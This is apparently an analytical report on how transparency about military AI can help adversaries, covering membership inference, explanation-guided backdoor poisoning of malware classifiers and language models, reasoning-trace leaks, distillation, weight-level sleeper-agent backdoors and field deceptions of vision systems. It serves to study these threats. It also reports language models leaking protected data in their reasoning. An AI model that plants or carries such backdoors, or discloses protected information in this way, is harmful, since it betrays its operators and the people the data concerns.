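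### Finding out what a model learned from

Membership inference means working out whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, showed that gradient explanations can reveal this. Training tends to push the boundary between labels away from the training examples, so small changes to those examples hardly affect the output. Their gradients are therefore small and vary little, so an attacker can calculate the variance of an explanation and guess that the example was in the training data if the variance is below some threshold.

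The attacker could submit examples and knew that half of them came from the training data, so guessing which ones did would be right 50% of the time. The attack beat guessing on shopping records and hospital stays, where the models had memorised much of their training data. The hospital model was 98% accurate on examples it had trained on and 52% on new ones. The attack failed on two collections of photographs and on two datasets with few features. It did no better than guessing when it used explanations from LIME. Wherever the attack worked with explanations, it also worked with confidence scores, and combining different kinds of information was no better than using the best one alone.

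Later attacks did work on photographs. Oksuz and colleagues describe one that alters the pixels an explanation marks as important and measures how the model's confidence changes. It identified 2.2–3.7% of the training pictures while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the others, though a version without explanations also did well. In *Explanations Leak* (2026), adding counterfactuals raised the accuracy of membership inference on brain recordings from 58% to 77%. *DeepLeak* (2026) tested 15 explanation methods and found that clipping, masking or adding noise to the explanations cut the leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while making the explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average.

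An enemy would struggle to use membership inference against a drone's recogniser, because it would need access to the model and the exact picture it wanted to check for in the training data. The technique might be more useful to an attacker who has planted poisoned pictures on public websites and wants to know whether any were used in training.

Some systems explain an output by showing the training examples that influenced it most, which reveals the data directly. Shokri and colleagues recovered almost all the training data of some simple models this way. A few odd examples, especially mislabelled ones, influenced the outputs for most possible inputs, so both an auditor and an enemy would want to see them.

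### Using explanations to choose poison

Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, used the explanation method SHAP to design a backdoor. Security companies often train their detectors on files that anyone can submit but get the labels from other antivirus programs, so the researchers used a clean-label attack, which doesn't require control of the labels. They used SHAP to find the features that most influenced the detector, and chose values for them that the detector didn't associate strongly with either harmless or malicious files. They put this pattern into harmless files for the training data, and later into malware.

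With full access to the model, the researchers changed 8 of the 2,351 features in 6,000 harmless files, or 1% of the training data. The detector then caught less than 3% of the malware that carried the same pattern, though it had previously caught all of it. The attack didn't depend on the owner's explanations, since detection still fell by about 82% when the researchers calculated SHAP values on a different type of model that they had trained themselves. That model used the same list of features as the target, so keeping the list secret may again matter more than keeping the explanations secret.

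Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, compared ways of choosing the values in the pattern. They always used SHAP to choose the features, so the experiment doesn't measure how much SHAP helped with that step. These are some of the results when they poisoned the harmless files that most resembled malware:

| How the attacker chose the values | Uses SHAP for the values? | Attack succeeded | Screening caught |
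|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest values | No | 98% | 100% of the poison |
| Common values with little influence | Yes | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| Values found together in harmless files | Yes | 87% | 0% |
| Values near the top of the normal range | No | 94% | 6% |

Two of these methods got past the screening and still usually worked, including one that chose its values without SHAP. Success depended heavily on which files the attacker poisoned. On a newer dataset, the rarest-values method succeeded 99% of the time when those files resembled malware and 16% when they were chosen at random. Utomo and colleagues changed the numerical descriptions of the files and did not build working programs.

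Explanations can also help attackers build backdoors into language models. *Trigger Where It Hurts* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2025) used SHAP, an explanation method, to find influential words, and its backdoor worked 97.8% of the time. That was 5.8% better than the best earlier method, which already worked well without SHAP.

### When a language model explains itself

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. An analyst might read this reasoning as an explanation of why a decision-support system recommended a target, but it can contain information that the answer omits. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) tested whether models would disclose protected personal records. In four families of models, between 3% and 49% of complete replies disclosed protected information only in the reasoning. For one model, Qwen3 8B, turning on reasoning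 reduced the share of answers that leaked from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies then leaked in the reasoning, the answer or both. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference.

Showing only a summary of a model's reasoning doesn't always prevent leaks. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) reports that one of Google's Gemini models almost never gave away a password in its answers, but often did in the reasoning summaries that customers see.

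In a military system, the protected information might be an informant's identity or the fact that an army can intercept a certain radio. An analyst may be cleared to see the target but not the source, so reasoning text could leak secrets inside the armed force even if no enemy sees it.

Hiding the reasoning protects those secrets better than it protects the model's abilities. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a model to write plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. They used it to write reasoning for replies from GPT-5.4 mini, which doesn't show its full reasoning, and trained a smaller model on the results. The smaller model scored 52.4% on a mathematics test, compared with 16.4% when trained on the answers and summaries alone. The attack took thousands of replies from GPT-5.4 mini, and that many would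 be hard to collect from Maven.

### Who sees the explanation

Most of these attackers sent their own queries and read the explanations that came back. A military system's explanations normally go to an operator, so an enemy would have to steal or capture them. Oksuz and colleagues argue that security researchers should treat querying a system and stealing its explanations as different threats, because limiting queries does not protect a stolen explanation.

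What an enemy can learn from a captured device depends on where the software calculates the explanations. A device that calculates gradients itself must hold the model's weights, and an enemy who extracts the weights doesn't need the explanations. If a distant server does the calculation, the device may hold only a log of pictures and heatmaps. Milli and colleagues used ordinary pictures picked at random in their copying experiments, so a log of similar pictures with their raw gradients would give an enemy much the same material. A coloured overlay on a screen contains less information, and it is unclear whether an enemy could rebuild a model from it.

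Heatmaps can also reveal what a sensor recorded. Oksuz and colleagues describe experiments in which an explanation helped attackers reconstruct the image it explained. Deleting old logs, encrypting the rest and restricting who can open them would therefore be a better precaution than deleting the images and keeping the heatmaps.

A published explanation reaches every enemy at once, and nobody can recall it. The risk also depends on how many explanations a government releases. A single heatmap showing why a recogniser mistook a bus for a lorry would expose a very simple model completely, but would probably reveal far too little to copy a large network. A public website that explained why the recogniser classified any uploaded picture as it did would be much more dangerous.

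### Model cards, dataset descriptions and test reports

A model card is a short standard document about a trained model. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) lists what the usual template covers, including the architecture, training data, intended uses and performance under different conditions. A similar template for datasets covers how the developers collected and labelled the data, whether the dataset relies on outside links, and how often they will update it.

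No published experiment appears to have given such a document, or a test report, to one group of attackers, withheld it from another, and compared their success. The risk has to be inferred from experiments on the individual facts these documents contain. For example, attackers needed outside links and update schedules to poison web datasets and Wikipedia snapshots. Knowing the name of the architecture seems to help attackers much less.

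Appel wants to add a security section to system documentation, covering query limits, defences and the results of security tests. She warns that the section might help attackers target their attacks, but hopes that filling it in would make developers think about security. She suggests attacking systems with and without the new documentation to see which resist better. This would test whether writing the documentation improves a system's security, but it would measure how much the documentation helps attackers only if they could read it.

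Many existing documents contain less than their templates suggest. Appel cites a study that found fewer than 20% of model cards had anything in the section on risks, limitations and biases. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) found that most system cards, which are meant to cover the whole product, leave out access controls, logging and limits on use. Such gaps may hide weaknesses from buyers as well as attackers. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI-generated child abuse images, lists the same tradeoff as an open problem, because model cards that help responsible users find well-protected models also help offenders find vulnerable ones.

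The most sensitive part of a military system's documentation may be the record of where the system fails. Imagine a test report in which a recogniser finds 95% of vehicles on open ground but 55% of those under netting in snow. An enemy with 20 vehicles could expect it to find 19 in the open and 11 under the nets. The enemy could use this information without understanding machine learning, and would not need trial and error to find an inexpensive countermeasure that works.

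A report on how the army tested the system reveals less. It could state how many pictures the testers used, whether the testers were independent of the contractor, whether anyone tried to fool the system, and what score it had to reach. An enemy might notice that the listed test conditions don't include snow, but would have to guess whether the system does badly in it. The drawback is that legislators would have to guess too, and they would need the results to learn, for example, how often the system mistakes buses for lorries.

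An experiment could fairly easily measure how much a table of failures would help an enemy. Two teams could get the same vehicles, nets and decoys, with only one team allowed to read the table. DARPA's SABER programme already plans to vary how much its attackers know, so it could include test reports in what it gives them.

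## What has been observed in the field

Until someone runs that experiment, the nearest substitute is what adversaries have done in wars and military trials. For each incident, it matters what the adversary did and how it had learned enough to do it. It might have read something the owner disclosed, watched the system at work, captured one, used a spy, or guessed. Adversaries rarely say which, so outsiders mostly have to infer this from the dates and from how much knowledge the trick required.

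### Tyres on Russian bombers

In late August 2023, a satellite photographed Russian Tu-95 bombers at Engels air base with tyres laid across their wings and fuselages. Ukrainian drones had repeatedly attacked the base, which is about 300 miles from Ukraine. Tyres later appeared on other types of aircraft. By October 2024, the Tu-95s at Olenya, a base inside the Arctic Circle, had up to 20 tyres on each wing, according to DroneXL (2024).

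The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* argues that Russia put tyres on its bombers to confuse missiles that find their targets by comparing images. Some observers thought the tyres were padding against drones. The article relies on a September 2024 remark by Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Moore was describing the effect on software, but the headline treats her remark as confirmation of Russia's motive. There also seems to be no public evidence that tyres ever made a missile miss a bomber.

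The theory fits at least one Ukrainian weapon. In The War Zone's *Russia really is using tires to protect its bombers from attack*, a Ukrainian official explains that the land-attack version of the Neptune missile flies to a location by GPS, then uses an infrared camera to look for a target that matches a pre-loaded image. Missiles of this kind generally abort the attack if they find no match, so breaking up the bomber's infrared outline might be enough to stop the attack. Matching a stored image can be much simpler than running a neural network, so the tyres may provide little evidence of how well modern recognisers cope with such disguises.

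The official's interview disclosed the system in fair detail. But the tyres were already in place by August 28, 2023, around when the land-attack Neptune became public knowledge, so the interview may have come too late to matter. Britain and France had also given Ukraine Storm Shadow and SCALP missiles, which use infrared imaging too. Storm Shadow entered British service in 2003 and its type of seeker was publicly known, although Ukraine was not at first allowed to fire it into Russia. An engineer who knew only that some missiles compare images, and nothing about their software, could have thought of the tyres and tested them on an ordinary vision model.

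Moore was concerned about how long it takes to respond. She wanted users close to the fighting to be able to label new pictures and send them back to retrain the model. If a fix for the tyres takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day and break the model again. This is an argument for internal transparency, since users can't correct a model if they can't see how it fails. She also disclosed that Russia's trick works on many models, though Russia could have found that out by photographing its own aircraft.

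### Decoys and jamming

Russia has also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at Engels and of a submarine at a naval base, and has repainted some of its Black Sea warships in ways that may confuse image-matching weapons. Ukraine has used physical decoys more than Russia has, according to The War Zone. Painting a bomber on the ground requires knowing only that the enemy's system views targets from above, but the deception is weak because the painted bomber has no height and never moves.

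General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in August 2024 that an inflatable decoy of an F-35 fighter would no longer convince anyone by itself. The Air Force would also have to imitate the aircraft's signature (what it looks like to different sensors) and its "pattern of life", which presumably includes the people and vehicles that come and go around a real one. To do that, it would have to know which sensors the enemy uses. This gives any army another reason to protect its list of sensors.

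Jamming requires even less knowledge of the AI. Both sides in Ukraine drown out the radio links between drones and their pilots, and the satellite signals that drones navigate by. They can find the right frequencies by listening with a receiver or by examining a crashed drone.

Radio jamming gives both sides a reason to put recognition software on the drone itself. A seeker that compares images doesn't need a radio link during its final approach, so jamming can't stop it, and the drone can finish an attack after losing contact with its pilot. The enemy may then be able to recover the software from the wreckage.

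### Captured drones

Ukraine's military intelligence agency took apart a Russian attack drone called the V2U and published some of its findings in June 2025. The drone can apparently search for targets by itself. It had an Nvidia Jetson Orin processor in a Chinese-made minicomputer, and the investigators thought it navigated by comparing its camera view with stored images of the ground. Russia had disclosed none of this. The published findings mostly cover hardware and don't show whether Ukraine recovered a usable copy of the drone's recognition model.

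Encrypting the model might not be enough to protect it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Real Risks*, Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell (2022), from the US Army Cyber Institute, point out that model extraction works without decrypting anything. They imagine an enemy sending out different types of vehicle to see which ones the system reacts to, and admit that this would take time and equipment. An enemy with a captured drone that still works would need much less of both. It could put the drone in a warehouse, show its camera thousands of pictures, and record what it does.

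A designer can reduce this risk by having the drone erase its weights or decryption keys when it crashes. But many drones crash in a long war, and the enemy needs only one on which the erasure failed. No army is publicly known to have used a captured drone to develop a pattern that fools the rest of the fleet, and the system Starck and colleagues discuss is hypothetical.

### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

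Hauptman (2023), in *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, retells a popular story from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* about a trial of a person detector for DARPA's Squad X programme. The programme was meant to warn a squad when people approached. For six days, Marines walked around in front of the system to train it to recognise people. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch the robot without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him.

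The detector in DARPA's test had learned to recognise walking people, so the Marines somersaulted or hid in a box instead. They had no access to the detector's weights, but they knew more about it than most enemies would because they had supplied its training data. After six days of this, they could be fairly sure that the data included no somersaults. But hiding in a box is an obvious tactic, and an enemy without that knowledge might also try it. DARPA would have needed to test a second squad that had not taken part in the training to find out how much those six days helped.

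The story comes from Phil Root, a DARPA official. The account gives no figure for how often the detector noticed people who approached normally that day. Scharre says the result doesn't show what AI could do even in 2023. A slightly better sensor or an attentive sentry would have detected the deception, since Root recalls that "you could hear them giggling the whole time".

None of these tricks seems to have depended on a detailed technical disclosure. But armed forces have published very few model weights, architectures or tables of failures, so their enemies have had little chance to use them. The incidents are therefore better evidence that an adversary can do a lot without such material than that publishing it would be harmless.

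### Ukraine's battlefield data

Ukraine is the main exception to this reluctance to share, although it shares training data rather than finished models. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system that collects video from drone crews, had gathered two million hours of footage since 2022. In January 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister, said allies would be able to train their AI on the country's combat data. The ministry later described a platform on which partners can train models without direct access to its sensitive databases.

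Ukraine uses a form of graded disclosure in which the partner gets a trained model and Ukraine keeps the footage, which could show where its units operate and how they fight. This protects the footage better than the models. If several countries train models on the same footage, the models may share weaknesses, and Russia could capture one and practise on it before attacking the others.

Keeping the footage secret may also do little to stop Russia from building a surrogate model, because Russian drones film the same kinds of vehicle in the same fields and weather. In Suciu and colleagues' experiments on photographs, an attacker with similar data did nearly as well as one with the real training set. Details of how Ukraine films may deserve more protection than the footage itself, since knowing a drone's usual height and angle helped attackers design patterns that fool it.

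Russia also contributes to this dataset every time Ukraine films one of its tanks. Starck and colleagues describe how an army could exploit this by painting a red star on every armoured vehicle it thinks the enemy is photographing, so that the enemy's model learns to associate the star with armour. When war comes, the army would remove the stars and its tanks would escape detection. It could also paint stars on civilian vehicles so that the model mistakes them for targets.

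Making the tanks disappear is the less practical half of this plan. The star would have to be on nearly all the vehicles in the training data, because every tank without one teaches the model to use other features. That would be hard to arrange during a war, with thousands of drones filming. Making the model react to stars on civilian vehicles might take far fewer examples, as with a backdoor. Neither half requires Russia to know anything about the model, only that somebody will train one on the pictures. Starck and colleagues compare the idea to Operation Quicksilver, in which the Allies invented an army under General Patton to mislead the Germans before the Normandy landings.

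Such data also comes from outside the battlefield. *Open by Design, Exposed by Default* (2026), a commentary from the Swedish institute ISDP, argues that China increasingly treats data as a military resource and acquires civilian data in peacetime as part of this effort.

### Commercial models underneath military systems

An army can protect its own data and still depend on a model that it didn't train. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that commercial foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt to many tasks, give an enemy more ways to attack the military systems that use them. It suggests that military AI may need to be entirely separate from such models.

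Commercial AI models plausibly pose security risks to the armies that use them. Anyone can add to the public text that these models learn from, their suppliers can change them, and their customers may include enemies. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) mentions reports that Iran has used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. But commercial models also have many customers who report faults, while an army that builds its own model would have to find its faults by itself.

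Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, is more worried about copying. He argues that Chinese firms have used distillation to catch up with the American models the Pentagon's systems depend on. Distillation trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", without needing the teacher's weights. Elbaum cites the Arena leaderboard, where the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. He calls distillation a major driver of this progress, but the smaller gap doesn't show how much it contributed.

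One of his examples understates the cost of copying a model. He writes that Stanford researchers distilled Meta's Llama for $600, when Llama had cost $82,000 to train. The researchers started with Llama's published weights and trained them further on answers from an OpenAI model, and the $600 covered only that further training. A rival with a good base model of its own could still save a great deal of work by training it on another model's answers.

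Attackers could also use a distilled copy of a commercial model as a surrogate for developing attacks on the military version, but it is unclear how well this would work. The copy would lack the army's private data, the army's instructions to the model and the model's connections to other software, and attacks often depend on these. A copy can also answer most questions much as the original does and still fail on different inputs.

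Elbaum wants the Pentagon to place liaison officers in AI companies and to get exclusive use of breakthrough models for a period before their public release. During that time, rivals couldn't collect outputs to copy. But outside researchers couldn't look for flaws either, so soldiers would be using the model when the fewest people had examined it. He also wants the Pentagon to keep refining its models with fresh data from the war zone, subject to automated safety checks. This would help with problems like the tyres, but retraining on operational data carries the usual risk of poisoning.

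In September 2026, a US appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk and accepted that a vendor's ability to influence its own model can be a security risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the ruling still stood in mid-November, although a California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August.

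### Poisoned files and propaganda in civilian supply chains

Developers also download models and datasets from public websites called hubs, and attackers have put malicious files there. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites files that the security company JFrog found in 2024, which ran an attacker's code as soon as someone loaded the model. This is an ordinary computer attack delivered in a model file, and safer file formats and scanning programs can stop it.

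A model can learn a harmful behaviour that goes undetected. In *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft's security researchers describe this danger in coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. Poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model), they warn, can cause an agent to run code for an attacker. An army that uses such an agent to maintain its targeting software could be exposed even if the targeting model itself has not been poisoned.

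Microsoft researchers have also demonstrated a technique called Lazarus, which plants a backdoor by making small changes to a model's weights, so an attacker may not need to train anything. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, an agent using the altered model carries out the attacker's command when it meets a particular trigger. Kobie (2026) reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* that Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique outside the laboratory. The malicious files on hubs are therefore evidence that real attackers use this delivery route, but not that they have used it to deliver this kind of backdoor.

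Someone who uploads a poisoned model to a hub usually doesn't know who will download it, which is one more reason for an army not to announce which base model it will adopt. Records of a model's origin, such as model cards and signatures, help the army check what it has received, but *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, cautions that they don't establish that the model behaves safely. A poisoned model can have a valid signature that proves which supplier it came from.

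Propaganda has reached training data. In Breaking Defense's *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing* (2026), the analyst Mark Ginsberg describes an audit of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many AI developers train on. Researchers at the Atlantic Council found that it contained material from the Pravda network, a pro-Kremlin operation, and from a Chinese influence operation. When the researchers prompted one major model with public weights, it repeated some of this content almost word for word. CEPA's *How to make AI tell the truth* reports that a Russian disinformation network published more than six million coordinated articles in one year.

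The people behind these articles needed to know only that AI companies train on the web, which the companies have said themselves. But the articles may have been written mainly for human readers and search engines. Finding them in an archive also doesn't show that they changed a model's judgement on anything that matters to an army, and a model that can recite propaganda on request may not treat it as true or produce it unprompted. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors, so Ginsberg overstates when he writes that the only remedy for poisoned weights is to retrain the model completely.

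Ginsberg also points out that governments distort training data by withholding information. Iran shut down its internet during unrest, Israel restricts reporters' access to Gaza, and the US government has pressed satellite companies to publish fewer images. A model trained on what remains will contain less information about those places. So a government that hides images from its enemies may also be keeping them out of the training data for commercial models that its own analysts use.

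### Evidence that armies want to do it

Bresnick and Probasco argue that the spread of AI analysis based on large amounts of data makes corrupting that data a possible military strategy, which could profoundly affect civilian uses of data. They list the United States, Russia, China and Israel among the countries adopting decision-support systems. As more armies rely on such systems, more of them have a reason to corrupt a rival's data and are vulnerable to the same attack.

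Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should secretly poison the training data of its adversaries' military AI, even in peacetime. He proposes doing this under Title 50 of the US Code, which requires a written finding by the president and notice to Congress for covert action. The aim would be to make an enemy's drones misidentify American vehicles, for example, or to make its commanders distrust their software and fall back on slower human judgement.

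Conti thinks the most reliable method would be using an engineer inside the enemy's programme, though this would also be the hardest and riskiest. An insider would have access to the data and knowledge of the model, so what the enemy had published would hardly matter. He also suggests introducing small distortions gradually and planting backdoors.

He writes that recruiting people for this is "not hypothetical", but his evidence is that China produces the most AI talent and that over 90% of Chinese students who take AI doctorates in the United States stay there. This shows that there are possible recruits, but not that any operation has taken place. He describes no successful poisoning, and says corrupted data might "statistically increase the likelihood" of misidentification without guaranteeing it. He also warns that the United States is vulnerable to poisoning because its military uses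 open-source, commercial and foreign data, and that an enemy could blame America if a poisoned system killed civilians.

The article is one officer's opinion and doesn't represent the US government. It is still modest evidence of intent, because a serving officer made a detailed public case for the idea on a website run by the US Military Academy. A later post on the same site, the Lieber Institute's *Poisoned Wells Before The War*, argues that the laws of war can deal with data poisoning once fighting has begun, and that the hard legal questions concern the period before. Poisoning would also be most useful before the fighting, while the enemy is still training the models it will fight with.

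### Why the lack of a confirmed case is hard to interpret

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone poisoning a military AI model in service. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) writes that data poisoning is no longer hypothetical and presents four representative cases, but none involves a military model in service. Two were research: the attacks on web datasets by Carlini and colleagues, and a 2018 study of models that recommend doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The other two are the Pravda network and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to misbehave in 2016. Ginsberg writes that it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered data poisoning in its own systems.

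The victim might not know about a backdoor, because backdoors are hard to find in testing. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also describes this difficulty. Hershkovitz suggests that a trigger could be something that exists only in wartime, such as a marking on enemy vehicles or a type of radio interference, so peacetime tests would never set it off. When the trigger did appear, the failure could look like ordinary drift, the gradual loss of accuracy that occurs when the world changes but the model isn't updated.

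An army that found a poisoned model would have good reasons to keep quiet. By announcing the discovery, it would let the attacker know that the attack had worked and that a new one was needed. It would also worry allies who use the same model. The attacker would probably stay silent too, since poisoning is a clandestine capability in Green and Long's sense. Outsiders can't examine military models the way they can examine models on a public hub.

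The public record also over-represents deception that is easy to see, such as tyres placed on aircraft wings, which commercial satellites can photograph. A backdoor in an AI system wouldn't appear in those images, so crude deception would dominate the known cases even if armies often used more sophisticated methods.

A short calculation shows how little the silence proves. Let *p* be the probability, before taking the silence into account, that someone has poisoned at least one military model in service. Let *d* be the probability that the public would have heard about it by now if they had. If there are no false reports, then after hearing nothing the probability is

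*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose *p*, the probability of poisoning before considering the lack of public reports, is 50%. For public models that thousands of researchers inspect, *d*, the chance that the public would learn of a poisoned model, might be 80%, and the lack of reports would lower the probability from 50% to 17%. For military models, suppose the owner would notice a poisoned model one time in four, and the public would learn of one in five of those. Then *d* is 5%, and the lack of reports lowers the probability only to 49%. Someone who started at 2% would also end up close to 2%, so the lack of reports barely changes either estimate.

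## Case reports of what secrecy costs

Armed forces keep secret both their mistakes with AI and attacks on their AI systems. When a mistake kills people, outsiders have to work out from leaks, satellite images and lists of the dead whether software contributed.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The best count of the dead comes from Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts. It has identified 157 of them, including 123 children, and thinks the total is no higher than 168, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The building was once part of the Revolutionary Guard base next to it, but Iran fenced it off and converted it into a school more than a decade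 ago.

An American missile almost certainly hit the school. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. President Trump has said he doesn't think the United States did it, and his administration has not formally accepted responsibility. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" in September to believe that the strike was a war crime.

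Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from anonymous officials. They agree that American databases still listed the building as a military site. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the database that planners use to develop targets. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites CNN sources who say that senior commanders also bypassed warnings about out-of-date intelligence because they were rushing to provide targets for the start of the war.

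Accounts of the software's role have changed. In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the error came from target lists that human analysts had compiled over decades. By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review were telling Bloomberg that some personnel had relied too heavily on Maven, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). Planners entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users had expected the software to flag outdated records, though it isn't clear why.

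Both accounts could be right, because Maven may have worked as designed while its users relied on it for a check it didn't perform. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say the AI systems used in the war largely did what their programmers intended. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, also think the evidence so far points to wider failures in targeting rather than a discrete AI error. If so, one sentence telling users that Maven doesn't check the age of a record might have done more good than an explanation of a neural network.

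Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for spotting deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to a person familiar with the work, the company has added features since the strike that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Such a check was therefore possible, but outsiders would have to read the contract to know whether Palantir should have provided it earlier. The Pentagon says only that the incident is still under investigation, and it has not publicly answered the more than 120 House Democrats who asked in March what part Maven played.

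### What a report could say without helping Iran

Outsiders also can't tell from the leaks whether a warning about the school ever appeared on a Maven screen. CNN's sources described warnings built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), while Bloomberg's sources described users who expected Maven itself to provide such warnings. If a warning did appear in Maven, a commander may have dismissed it. If it was lost when planners moved the target from one program to another, the design was at fault, and the same thing could happen again even with a more careful commander.

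Outsiders also don't know whether anyone opened the school's record or how long they spent on it, nor do they know whether Central Command carried out target vetting, an optional check on the underlying intelligence. Claude reportedly summarised documents inside Maven, but nobody outside knows whether any were about Minab. More than 1,000 other targets were attacked that day, some perhaps on the basis of equally old records.

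Militaries usually object that publishing such answers would show the enemy which weaknesses to exploit. This is a good reason to keep some of the answers secret. A list of Iranian sites with seven-year-old imagery would show Iran which places the Americans weren't watching, and Iran could use the empty ones as decoys. But Iran would gain very little from learning that a warning appeared and a commander overrode it, and it already knows from the press that American target records can be years out of date. A group of senators asked in July for "an unclassified accounting of what happened", and the Pentagon could probably write one that left out the list.

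### Whether investigators and Congress could do the job in private

Accountability doesn't always require publicity, since investigators and legislators can examine secrets on the public's behalf. This partly worked at Minab. Within a week, the military's first two reviews pointed to an American strike. An officer from outside Central Command then led an independent investigation and reportedly submitted a first version of the findings in April. Palantir changed its software even though no report had been published.

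But Central Command kept the findings to itself. Cohen's sources say it "locked down" the interviews so that only a handful of officers could read them, although commanders were still attacking Iran and could have used the lessons. They also say nobody ordered the usual third stage of the damage review, in which analysts go through all the relevant intelligence. A US official told CNN that the independent inquiry replaced this stage, and that the delay came from having to examine failures going back years. Even if that is true, it doesn't explain why other commanders couldn't see a preliminary warning.

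The senators who wrote in July had not received the investigation either. Mike Rounds, a senator from the governing Republican party who sits on both the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, also told the Associated Press that Congress had not got enough information. When Torpey wrote on September 20, almost seven months after the strike on Minab, the Pentagon still had not released its findings. In 2021, by contrast, it took responsibility within a month for a missile that killed ten civilians in Kabul and gave details of the operation, so secret targeting methods evidently don't make a long silence unavoidable.

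The silence also hurt the United States. Iran had shut down its internet and kept out most foreign journalists, so its government controlled the story. Its footballers arrived at the World Cup wearing pins with the number 168, the official death toll, and its negotiators called themselves "Minab 168". According to Shalev, UN investigators wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. An American report might not have changed the investigators' conclusion, and could have strengthened it, so the Pentagon may have stayed silent for reasons unrelated to protecting Maven.

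### Israel's targeting software in Gaza

Most public information about Israel's targeting software in Gaza comes from investigative journalism. *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, reported in 2023 on a system called the Gospel, which recommends buildings to attack, and in 2024 on Lavender, which rates how likely individuals are to be militants. The Lavender story was based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

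Kane and Chaudhry repeat its main figures. Lavender flagged some 37,000 people, officers put the error rate at about 10%, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. At that speed, checking all 37,000 would take about 206 hours, roughly one working week for five people. The Israeli military, in a statement the Guardian published in April 2024, denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. It has confirmed that a tool exists, but not the figures or the officers' account of how their colleagues used it.

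If a 10% error rate applied to everyone on the list, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly flagged. But outsiders don't know who counted as a militant, so it is hard to say what counted as an error. They also don't know how representative the officers' sample was, or whether the army later changed the score at which Lavender flagged someone. The army could publish an error rate and its method of measurement without revealing what information Lavender uses. A militant trying to stay off the list would learn little from that.

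Knowing what information Lavender uses would be much more helpful to a militant. In 2021 an Israeli brigadier general, whom *+972* later identified as the commander of the signals intelligence agency Unit 8200, published a book under his initials about building a "target machine". His examples of suspicious behaviour included changing phones every few months and belonging to a chat group with a known militant. The book doesn't name Lavender, and the real system may work differently. Still, it is odd that a senior officer could publish examples of what such a machine looks for while the public has no official figure for how often one is wrong.

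### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls this combination of secrecy and AI a "double black box". Her book of that name came out in 2025, and the Miller Center's *Losing public law values* is an excerpt from it. The first box is the national security agencies, which the public can't see inside, and the second is AI, because even the officials who use it may not know how it reached a recommendation.

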